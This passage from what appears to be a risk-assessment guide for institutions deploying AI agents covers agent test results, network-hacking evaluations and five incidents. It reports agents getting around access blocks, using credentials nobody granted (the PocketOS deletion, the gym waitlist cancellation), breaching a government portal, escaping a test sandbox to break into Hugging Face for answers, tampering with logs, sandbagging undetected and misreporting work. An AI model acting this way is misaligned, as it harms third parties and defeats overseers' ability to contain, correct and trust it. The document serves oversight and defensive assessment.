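These rates support the threat modeller's pessimistic assumption that somebody will eventually hijack an agent that reads messages from the public. They are still useful for comparing models and for estimating how much work an attack takes. CAISI cautions against relying on averages alone. The five actions it tested ranged from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program, and an assessor who saw only the 57% average would not know that the malicious program was both easy to trigger and very damaging.

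### What agents do when nobody attacks them

OpenAI also tested its models in simulated workplaces with no attacker present. The workplaces included email, messaging, project management and sales software. OpenAI made the tasks difficult on purpose, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. The researchers ran the models with and without a "confirmation policy", which is a set of written instructions on when the agent should stop and ask the user, for example before a purchase.

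| Harmful outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
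| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The newer model did far better. These rates come from tasks designed to cause trouble, so they do not measure how often ordinary work goes wrong. The policy cut the older model's unauthorised transactions by four fifths but had no effect on the newer model's disclosure of data. Even with the policy, GPT-6 Astra made an unauthorised transaction in 4.3% of the relevant tests. A payment system that blocks each payment until a person approves it does not depend on the model following an instruction.

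In one set of tests, OpenAI examined what agents do when an access error or a content restriction blocks them partway through a task. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the block in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off the outer layers of protection that might have stopped the agent. Still, 19% is high for behaviour that an institution would discipline in an employee. A network administrator may expect an agent to stop when it is denied access, but the agent may try to get around the restriction.

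In another test, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking exercises and planted an easier target in the surrounding test equipment, which the models were not supposed to attack. OpenAI wrote the test after the Hugging Face incident, in which its models had left their testing environment. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The test involved only two planted services, and OpenAI writes that it does not establish how GPT-6 Astra would treat every boundary in real settings.

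On 28 September, less than four weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI reported that the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people rely on. In OpenAI's own simulation, based on more than 54,000 of its coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. Both findings can be true, because a model can become better at resisting one kind of shortcut and worse at resisting another. OpenAI has an interest in showing improvement, but it also reported that Astra sometimes used privileged access without clear approval or gave automated jobs broader permissions than they needed. Reviewers will learn more by asking a vendor which kinds of misbehaviour it tested for than by asking whether the model is "aligned".

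Agents also sometimes misreport their work, which makes the other failures harder to find. On coding tasks that OpenAI chose to elicit dishonesty, GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading statements, such as claiming to have done a check it had not done, four times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

All of these results show how an agent would behave at work only if it behaves the same way in tests, and there are reasons to doubt that it does. OpenAI found that models sometimes reason about how someone will grade or monitor them, and it lists this awareness among the limits of its own results. When its researchers told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on purpose, the model could do so without the monitoring system detecting it, but this does not show that it would do so unprompted. In April 2026 AISI put an agent called OpenClaw in a closed test environment and took steps to hide its own involvement. The agent still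 identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

An agent that can work out who is testing it can presumably also tell that it is being tested. Nobody knows how much this awareness changes the published rates. The most likely error is that tests make agents look better than they are.

### When several agents work together

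An institution may approve an agent based on tests like these and then run several copies of it as a team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents that behave well alone also behave well in a team. For each of five Claude models, it compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on that model. Each model ran about 30 times in each setup.

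In the main task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. They had 400 patient records to learn from, and the program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the task tested which one the agents would sacrifice.

Teams of agents gave up more safety than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only about 1 and 5 points for the two weakest models. In a second task, however, where the agents built a news recommender and had to trade misinformation against views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Neither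 a model's strength nor its behaviour when working alone predicted how its team would behave.

Much of the sepsis gap seems to come from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix it when they did notice. They tended to stay within their assigned part. Across the models, the single agent's average advantage was 24 points, but it shrank to 4 once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the problem and tried to fix it. The language model that labelled the transcripts knew how each run had ended, which could have biased its labels, although it had to quote evidence for each one. In the news task, the same behaviours explained much less of the gap.

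Peer review and a group chat did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to name one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. Giving one agent that authority creates a security risk that the study did not measure. If hijacked, the safety lead could do more damage than any of eight agents confined to their own files, which would make it an attacker's preferred target. A compromise would be to let the lead test everything and stop a release, but not edit files.

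*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that work for different people and share a scarce resource. It compared separate agents with one coordinator that served everybody, using 77 scenarios and up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. The separate agents produced worse results for the group than the coordinator in all four environments.

The clinic scenario is the closest to a public service. Urgent patients contact a fully booked clinic, and for each one somebody has to move a routine appointment, rebook the displaced patient and tell them about the change. When the facts about a patient's urgency arrived over several calls, the coordinator based on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded for 93% of urgent patients, and separate agents based on the same model succeeded for 57%. With Claude Opus 5, the figures were 85% and 70%. Missing information usually didn't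 cause the Opus 5 agents' failures. In 80% of these failures, some agent had every relevant fact by the end, but the patient still had no timely appointment.

In another environment, agents working for different researchers shared a computing budget too small for all of their jobs. As the group grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that did anything fell from 82% to 25%. Agents from OpenAI and Alibaba also stopped or shrank other people's jobs without asking, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Claude Opus 5 never did this. These interventions are hard to judge because they usually raised the group's total, but a department would reasonably call it a breach if a colleague's agent stopped its overnight job.

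Simple instructions raised Opus 5's success rate in the clinic from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. Paliskara and colleagues told every agent not to pass urgent patients on to an alternative, to act on information from relatives and to book before ending the call. However, a different remedy worked in each environment, so a hospital could not simply copy one. Using a single coordinator also has a drawback that the scores don't measure, because the coordinator has to see every user's requests, which least privilege exists to avoid.

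Both studies deliberately created conflicts in which not every goal could be met, so they show how teams of agents fail under pressure rather than how often they fail in normal use. In practice, an assessor's approval of one agent does not extend to a group of agents, which needs its own test.

### The UK network tests

AISI's tests on simulated company networks measure what a model can do if it tries, whereas the tests described so far measured what agents tend to do. AISI's results therefore help show how much harm an assessor should treat as possible. AISI reported that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack on an earlier, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then spent five months building a harder network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's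 GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

Zero Energy is the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the network's defences, which include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a separate workstation for administrators and software that detects attacks on individual machines. AISI did not plant a way in. The models started on a machine connected to the network, without any login, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems. They received no help beyond being given that goal.

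Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports results that AISI published on 1 December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack:

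- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse.
- Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms.
- One Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The systems lacked patches issued since September 2026.
- A configuration error let the models reach internal systems from the start.
- The network was small and had no cloud services, which is unusual today.

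Other conditions may have led the test to understate what the models can do. The network had no real users to trick and no neglected old systems, and AISI believes that more money, better software around the model or a human helper would improve the results. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks by themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The models still have limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in a separate evaluation by the security company, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard"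 challenges and none of the "Elite" ones.

The configuration error makes the result weaker evidence about outside attackers, who would first have to get into the network. The error hardly matters for an institution's own agent, which is already inside. If that agent were hijacked, or were determined to get past an obstacle, it would start from roughly the position the models had by accident, often with a valid login as well.

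The list of privileges in a threat model records what an agent may do, but a model at this level may be able to gain access that nobody granted. If an agent can run its own commands, an assessor's estimate of the blast radius should therefore also include every system its machine can connect to. An agent with three fixed tools and no command line is much safer, because it has no means of carrying out such an attack. For an agent that can run commands, restricting its machine's connections helps, as does a team that watches for intrusions, which the test lacked.

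It is fair to object today that the safeguards were disabled, since an institution that buys GPT-6 Astra gets them switched on. That objection may not hold for long, because Haigh expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027. He advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

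### Designing a local trial

The benefits office from the previous section has removed its reset tool and restricted where replies can go. It still needs a test to measure the two remaining risks in its threat model: how often an outsider can get the agent to send a claimant an official message with a fraudulent link, and how often the agent, without any attacker, tells a claimant who reported them. For the paths it has closed, the office only has to check that the code blocks the action every time.

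A public body can run such a trial. *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how the UK's Government Cyber Coordination Centre has been exploring how to use leading models safely in defending government systems. A benefits office can run a much smaller trial, but it has to test the agent it will use, with the same model version, standing instructions, tools and permissions. The test data should also come in the formats claimants send, including scanned letters, photographs of forms and long email threads, because the results for Opus 4.6 show how much two settings can differ. The people in the records should be invented, but realistic enough that the agent has little reason to suspect a test.

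The trial must have no access to real systems. In July 2026, agents in AISI's own hacking tests took unsanctioned action on the live internet 19 times in 122 runs, according to the institute's technical paper, which Willison quotes. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm. An office testing an email agent faces a smaller danger, but if a connection to the real mail server is left in place by mistake, the agent could send a false decision to a claimant. Someone should also watch the trial while it runs. After several such incidents, NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, warned that relying on detection after the fact will not be enough.

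The trial without an attacker should consist mostly of the office's normal work, with some deliberately difficult cases, such as two claimants with the same name, a record the agent cannot open, a request it cannot fulfil or an instruction with two meanings. Each case needs a safe way to finish, because the office would learn little from watching the agent fail at an impossible task. Testers should count the agent's actions from the system's logs, because the agent's own summary may leave some out. They should also give the agent as much computing time as it will have in use, since AISI found that limits on computing change what agents appear able to do.

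The office needs testers who can adapt their attacks. They can begin with known attacks, and Dziemian and colleagues have published their test software and offer evaluation on their full benchmark on request. But the rise in attack success from 11% to 81% in CAISI's tests came from people who studied one model for a short time. Testers should know how the agent is set up, see its replies and be free to change their approach. They should then measure each promising attack on tasks they did not use to develop it.

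A small team will miss some attacks that work. In the competition, about one in 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. At that rate, a tester who stopped after 100 attempts would have a 61% chance of finding nothing. If a two-week test finds no successful attacks, the result therefore mostly reflects how much testing the office paid for.

The number of runs also limits what the office can conclude from ordinary work. If the agent's true failure rate is 1%, there is a 74% chance that 30 runs will show no failure. The chance falls to about 5% with 300 runs, so it takes about that many clean runs to make a 1% failure rate implausible. Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives roughly the highest failure rate that is still plausible by this standard. The 129 browser scenarios without a successful attack on Opus 5, counted as one run each, are thus compatible with an attack success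 rate of up to about 2.3%. The runs also have to differ from each other in the way real cases do, because 300 repetitions of one email mainly show how the agent handles that email.

The number of test runs needed depends on how much harm a failure could cause. If the office answers 400 messages a day, a failure rate of 1% means four bad replies a day. That may be tolerable if the error is a wrong opening time. But if a bad reply could reveal who reported a claimant, even 3,000 runs without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.1%, or two such replies a week. No trial the office could afford would be large enough to show that this risk is acceptable, so the office should not give the agent access to caseworkers' notes, however well it performs.

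A clean result also applies only to the version that the office tested. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted the old attacks much better than its predecessor, but new ones still worked against it. GPT-6 Astra improved on most of OpenAI's tests but got worse on one of AISI's. The office should therefore repeat the whole trial whenever the model changes, keeping every attack that has ever worked and giving the testers time to look for new ones. After the other changes that reopen the threat model, it should repeat the trial for the paths they affect.

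## Incidents in deployed systems and in testing

Incident reports describe unplanned failures on live networks, whereas a trial covers only the situations its designers think of. The people who write the reports usually have a stake in how the incident is presented. Five cases from 2025 and 2026 are documented well enough to compare, and their causes differ. Thieves stole a chat agent's credentials at Drift, and a coding agent at PocketOS had far too much access. Agents working in a gym's booking system and on an Australian government portal used methods that nobody had approved. Containment failed when OpenAI tested its models' hacking skills. For each case, an assessor can ask what access the agent had, what it did, who noticed and when, what people could undo, and which question would have exposed the weakness beforehand.

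### Drift and the stolen tokens

Drift, owned by the sales software firm Salesloft, is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. It connects to those companies' other systems, such as Salesforce, where many companies keep sales and support records. Each connection relies on a token, a credential that gives access to any program that presents it.

Attackers got into Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole access tokens, according to the law firm McDermott's client alert, *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. From 8 to 18 August they used the tokens to copy data from companies' Salesforce accounts. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google's threat researchers knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. CyberScoop quotes Google's wording as "potentially impacted", so the number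 with confirmed losses may be lower.

The attackers needed only the access that customers had given Drift. They did not have to hijack the model, so the attack would have worked even if the model had scored perfectly in a hijacking test. Any connected application carries this risk, but an agent is more useful the more systems it connects to, and the vendor of a popular agent may hold keys to hundreds of organisations.

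Salesloft announced on 20 August that it had detected a security issue, and it asked customers to reconnect the software. The notice did not mention stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). Google described the theft publicly on 26 August, eighteen days after the copying began. It added that the attackers had not exploited any flaw in Salesforce, so a customer who reviewed only Salesforce's security would have found nothing wrong.

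Revoking the tokens ended the attackers' access, but they still had the stolen data, which some of the affected companies expect them to use in later attacks. The attackers also opened a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes on 9 August, in addition to taking data from Salesforce, according to the security company Wiz. Wiz advises customers to replace the credentials of every application connected to Drift, which they can do quickly only if they already have a list of those connections.

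It would have been useful to ask beforehand what a thief could do with the credentials this vendor holds, and whether anyone would notice. Asking this leads to narrower permissions and to alerts on bulk downloads. The attackers also stole refresh tokens, which programs use to obtain new access tokens, so a short expiry time would have helped only if it applied to refresh tokens too.

### PocketOS and the deleted database

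PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates this to 24 April 2026.

A Claude-powered Cursor agent at PocketOS ran into a credential that did not match. VPN Central's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds* describes how the agent then found a token for Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held live customer data. The deletion took one command and nine seconds. Railway's system deleted the volume's backups along with it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding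 agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*.

The agent made a bad choice when it used a token that nobody had given it for the task. PocketOS lost so much because the token had excess permissions that let it delete live data, and the backups were deleted too. If the token had covered only the staging environment, the same choice would have deleted just a test copy.

The damage was obvious at once, and Crane published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the next day. The model wrote the "confession" after the incident. Investigators can check its description of the agent's actions against logs, but the text is poor evidence of why the agent took them, because a model can write a plausible explanation of almost anything.

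Railway first indicated that it could not recover the data but later recovered it. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reports that Railway also extended its policy of waiting 48 hours before a deletion becomes permanent. PocketOS depended on Railway for the recovery because it had no adequate copy of its own. A delay before permanent deletion is an attractive control because it works whatever the reason for the mistake and requires little beyond storage.

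The token would probably not have appeared on a list of deliberately granted permissions. It would have been better to check which credentials the agent could find on any machine or in any file it could read, and what the most powerful of them allowed. Checking whether one credential could destroy both the data and the backups would have exposed the weakness even if nobody had thought about agents.

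### The gym-booking agent

An Australian man asked OpenClaw, running on Anthropic's Claude, to book him into gym classes that filled up quickly. The Indian Express' *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026) identifies him as Andrew Bird, head of AI at an Australian firm, and reports that he first described the episode earlier in the year. It became widely known in August, when ABC News in Australia covered it.

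The agent found that the booking software did not properly check what a customer was allowed to do, and it reserved classes well outside the normal booking period. Bird was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him up. The agent replied that it had "tested this with the person in waitlist position #1", according to a message reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026). The test had cancelled that person's place on the list, and Bird was now third. He told the agent to put the other customer back, but it could not.

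The incident happened because of how Bird's agent chose to carry out his request. The Australian Signals Directorate classes this as specification gaming, its term for a shortcut that defeats the user's purpose. Nobody had stolen a credential, and the gym had not knowingly given the agent any special rights. Bird's wording may have contributed, since he asked whether a move was possible and the agent made one to find out.

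He learned of the cancellation because the agent reported it. Otherwise, the other customer would have discovered it at the gym. Little of the account has been independently confirmed. According to Entrepreneur's *A Man Asked His AI Assistant to Book a Gym Class*, Anthropic declined to comment and the software company would not discuss specific security matters, so the public record is mostly the user's account and the agent's messages. The booking period also varies between retellings, from several weeks in Schneier on Security to months in Information Age.

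An institution that runs an agent should ask whether the agent can change something that belongs to someone else, and whether it can experiment on the live system. If a patient asks a clinic's agent for an earlier appointment, the agent could do to another patient what Bird's agent did to a gym member. An institution that offers an online service should ask whether its server checks that the person cancelling a booking owns it. Anyone could have used the flaw in the gym's case, and the directorate advises service providers to expect agents to find such flaws quickly and on a large scale.

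### An outsider's agent in a government portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered the Medicare statistics portal of Services Australia, which administers the country's public health insurance. This is the best-documented case inside a public body, though the agency had not deployed the agent itself. ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026) describes the incident as the first known hack of a government website by an AI agent.

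Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes how the breach unfolded, based on emails and messages the government released to parliament in November. OpenAI was evaluating an internal model without the safeguards its public models have, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then turned to the statistics portal early on 19 June, Australian time. With only an ordinary visitor's access, it exploited a flaw in the public reporting page to make the server carry out its instructions without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files, and wrote a small test file to the server.

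OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or deleted anything. The harm seems to have been small, and the agency could close the flaw, though it could not undo the agent's access to the files. The delay in detecting the intrusion is more worrying. OpenAI found it in August, during a review of past agent activity, and on 10 September emailed an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff opened the email the next day, 84 days after the intrusion. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed at a parliamentary inquiry that the agency might never have discovered the intrusion otherwise.

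Services Australia could have asked whether it would notice a visitor using a public page to run instructions on the server behind it. An agent's operator should ask what the agent does when a website refuses a request. Kwon called the breach "not super-sophisticated", which suggests that an ordinary penetration test might have found the flaw first.

None of the five cases involves an agent that a public body or utility was running on its own network, although most government readers of incident reports need to judge that situation. The lack of such cases is weak evidence that these agents are safe, because if an agency's agent sends a wrong letter or changes the wrong record, the mistake is unlikely to make the news, and the agency may treat it as a clerical error.

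### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents have to find and exploit software weaknesses. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access but could reach a shared internal server that supplied software packages.

OpenAI's technical report describes how the agents used this server as a message board, leaving each other requests, tools and credentials. They also exploited previously unknown flaws in the server to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to their test, and broke in to get the answers instead of solving it. To do this, they used credentials that some Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on 41 of its production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

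Hugging Face detected the intrusion without help from OpenAI, through monitoring that uses language models to sort through security signals. It published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. An alert about activity on OpenAI's network on 19 July led OpenAI staff to link the company to the intrusion, and the two companies confirmed on 20 July that they had found the same credentials.

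OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 5 July, after the package server failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the server offline, blocked the routes they knew about, and let hacking tests resume on 7 July. The agents reached the internet again the next day.

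OpenAI explains that the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped the significance of the message board. The monitoring had worked at least partly, but nobody with the authority to stop the tests understood what the alerts meant. An assessor who asked only whether monitoring existed would have received an accurate but misleading answer. It would have been more useful to ask who must halt an agent, on what evidence, and whether the default is to halt it when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI has since made it a rule that teams receiving a severe alert should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

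The weakness in containment was easier to identify by reviewing the design. OpenAI had cut the agents off from the internet but not from a server that could reach it. A reviewer could have found that path by asking what an agent could reach after taking over each service it was allowed to use, even though nobody knew about the particular flaws. OpenAI also reports a simpler containment failure at Irregular, one of its outside testers, where a configuration mistake gave models access to the public internet during a test that was supposed to be isolated.

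Much of the damage could be repaired. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and found no tampering with its public models or datasets. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. Neither company could undo the copying of private data, some of which the agents had put in public repositories.

Hugging Face tried to use leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models' safety filters blocked the attack commands in the logs. It ran an open-weight model on its own machines instead, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. An institution that expects to use AI to investigate incidents should choose and test such a model in advance.

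### How far the Hugging Face case carries over

OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure the most the models could do. The Australian Signals Directorate stressed that the test did not reflect normal deployment. A prototype that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent, and never meant to release, did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller part.

OpenAI argues that its production safeguards would have identified the activity as unsafe. It says that its filters for dangerous hacking requests would have flagged the models' work on the test, and that a second model that reviews risky tool calls would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that it checked. OpenAI also reports that when it reran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the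 task fell by a factor of more than 100 in some experiments.

These results make a repeat on the same scale much less likely in a commercial product, but they are preliminary and come from the company with the most to gain from them. OpenAI gives the hundredfold reduction only as a ratio, so an assessor cannot tell what rate remains. The reviewing model's task was also easier than it would have been in July, because OpenAI checked it on runs already known to be dangerous. Those checks do not show how many harmless actions it would flag, and staff who receive too many false alarms may begin to ignore them. A flag also helps only if someone then stops the agent. On 27 June, responders investigated the alert but saw no need to stop the test.

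The filter for hacking requests is the least relevant of the three to a government office, because the office's requests look harmless. Some of the tasks that led to the incidents at OpenAI also looked harmless. In May, during training, an agent completing a spreadsheet could not open the files it needed and tried to break into the package server to get them. Another agent left the first request on the message board because it was missing a file about proteins. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was researching health spending. A filter for dangerous requests would probably not have stopped any of these tasks when they began.

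An institution also has to check which safeguards it would get. OpenAI describes the protective instructions and the reviewing model as features of its coding product, Codex. An agency that builds its own agent on the same model may have neither unless it adds them, and an agency that uses another developer's open-weight model would not have OpenAI's safeguards.

Impossible tasks seem to have driven much of the behaviour. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The longer agents worked, the more likely they were to take part. Ordinary offices also produce impossible tasks, such as a request for a deleted record, but they are less likely to let an agent work on one for days.

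The mechanism is therefore more likely to recur in other deployments than the scale. PocketOS and the gym case both involved commercial models doing routine work for ordinary users, and in both the agent got around an obstacle by using access that nobody had meant it to use. Those models came from Anthropic, so the cases do not contradict OpenAI's claims about its own safeguards. The cases are still a good reason to contain any agent that can run commands, and to give agents an acceptable way to report that a task is impossible. For an office with one agent and a few fixed tools, a coordinated break-in lasting several days is much less likely than this kind of workaround.

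### The five cases compared

| Case | Main cause | Who noticed, and when | What nobody could undo | Question that would have exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Stolen credentials | Salesloft, 12 days after the copying began | Copying of customer data | What could a thief do with the credentials this vendor holds? |
| PocketOS | Excess permissions | The company, almost at once | A 30-hour outage | Which credentials can the agent find, and can one delete the backups too? |
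| Gym booking | Agent's choice of means | The user, from the agent's message | Loss of a stranger's place | Can the agent change what belongs to someone else? |
| Medicare portal | Agent's choice of means, through a flaw in the portal | OpenAI, after nearly two months | Disclosure of internal files | Would anyone notice a visitor running instructions on the server? |
| Hugging Face | Failed containment | Hugging Face, within days | Copying of private data and code | What can the agent reach through each service it may use? |

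Faster detection would have helped in only some of these cases. The thefts at Drift and Hugging Face went on for days, so an earlier response would have saved some of the data. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and Bird learned of the cancelled booking too late to reverse it. To guard against quick, irreversible actions, an institution has to withhold permission, delay the effect or require approval first.

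The remedies also cannot replace one another. A better-behaved model would not have made Drift's tokens harder to steal, and replacing tokens more often would not have protected the gym member. PocketOS could have avoided its loss with either a more cautious agent or a narrower token, but it controlled only the token.

### What incident reports can show

One well-documented case is enough to show that a kind of failure happens and how. After the PocketOS incident, an assessor cannot reasonably write in a risk register that a coding agent confined to a staging task cannot delete live data. The report also describes the steps that led to the deletion, which other institutions can look for in their own systems.

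Incident reports do not give a failure rate, and Kumar and colleagues warn of this limitation in their own registry. The PocketOS deletion might be one failure in ten thousand comparable tasks or one in ten million. The number of reports could rise because agents are getting worse, because more people use them, or because journalists have become more interested.

First accounts are often wrong or incomplete. In its disclosure of 16 July, Hugging Face suspected that an attacker was using either a commercial model with its restrictions bypassed or an open-weight one, and described access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials. The 41 workers and four code repositories became public only later. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had yet to finish its own review after Hugging Face published a 23-page timeline in late July. In the Medicare case, TechRadar's *'This situation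 is obviously unacceptable'* noted in September that how the agent got in was not public. The offline reconstruction by Wang and colleagues, in which agents used a saved sign-in, may therefore have tested a different route from the one OpenAI described to Services Australia.

Incident databases can preserve such early errors. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in an international incident monitor, records "significant data loss" in a summary labelled as AI-generated. The entry dates from 27 April, before Railway's recovery of the data became known. Assessors who find cases in a database should read the latest account of each case before relying on it.

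Self-reporting skews the record further, because the public mostly hears about failures that someone noticed and chose to disclose. OpenAI did not disclose that its agents had written to outside websites until independent researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Australia PM Albanese says OpenAI agent breached government website in June*, says that OpenAI disclosed some incidents late because it had only just found them, and that it had chosen not to disclose others. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, far more than the number of detailed public accounts.

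OpenAI may look worse than its competitors partly because it has searched harder for incidents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, a review that covers around 50 petabytes of data. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed incidents. If a vendor reports none, an assessor should ask what it searched, over what period, and whether its logs would have shown an intrusion into someone else's system.

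Whoever reports an incident also chooses what to emphasise. Crane had reason to blame his suppliers, Hugging Face to reassure its users, and OpenAI to stress the unusual conditions of its test. Outside investigators can partly correct for this. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the Hugging Face case. In a summary of their findings, Greenblatt reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and that some worked for days to trick the scoring system, including by trying to tamper with logs. OpenAI also reports such attempts, but says the ones it saw did not alter the logs its monitors use. The investigators depended on OpenAI for access to the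 data, so their account is a check on the company's version, but not a fully independent one.

Legal reporting duties could make the record of incidents less selective. In September, Fortune (2026) found no US law that required OpenAI to disclose incidents of this kind. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office within 15 days, or within two days for the most severe. Those reports go to the regulator, not to every institution that uses the model, so an institution that wants to be told promptly about incidents needs a contract that requires it.

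Incident reports are most useful to an assessor as a source of tests. The benefits office could put a dummy credential in a file its agent can read, give the agent a task it cannot complete without more access, and count how often it uses the credential. In live use, the office could record the number of tasks the agent handles and every attempt it makes to exceed its permissions, including those the controls block. Within a few months, the office could calculate how often its agent makes such attempts in the office's own work, a rate that no public report can provide.

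## Surveys and outside reviews of readiness

Threat models and trials are only useful to an institution that can list its agents, identify what each one can reach, monitor them and stop them. Nobody traces the paths of an agent that is missing from the list, and staff cannot quickly shut out an agent if they do not know which credentials it holds. Several surveys in 2026 asked organisations about these abilities. Companies that sell security products, software or consultancy paid for most of these surveys, but audits and official inventories provide a partial check on the results.

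### What federal staff say about their own agencies

In May 2026 the research firm Market Connections surveyed 275 IT and security leaders in US civilian and defence agencies. This is the Netskope-sponsored survey that Kovalsky relies on. In it, 24% of respondents claimed high or complete visibility into AI interactions through APIs, the interfaces programs use to call each other. Only 11% said their agency had fully integrated AI into its zero trust design, though 78% agreed that AI agents belong there.

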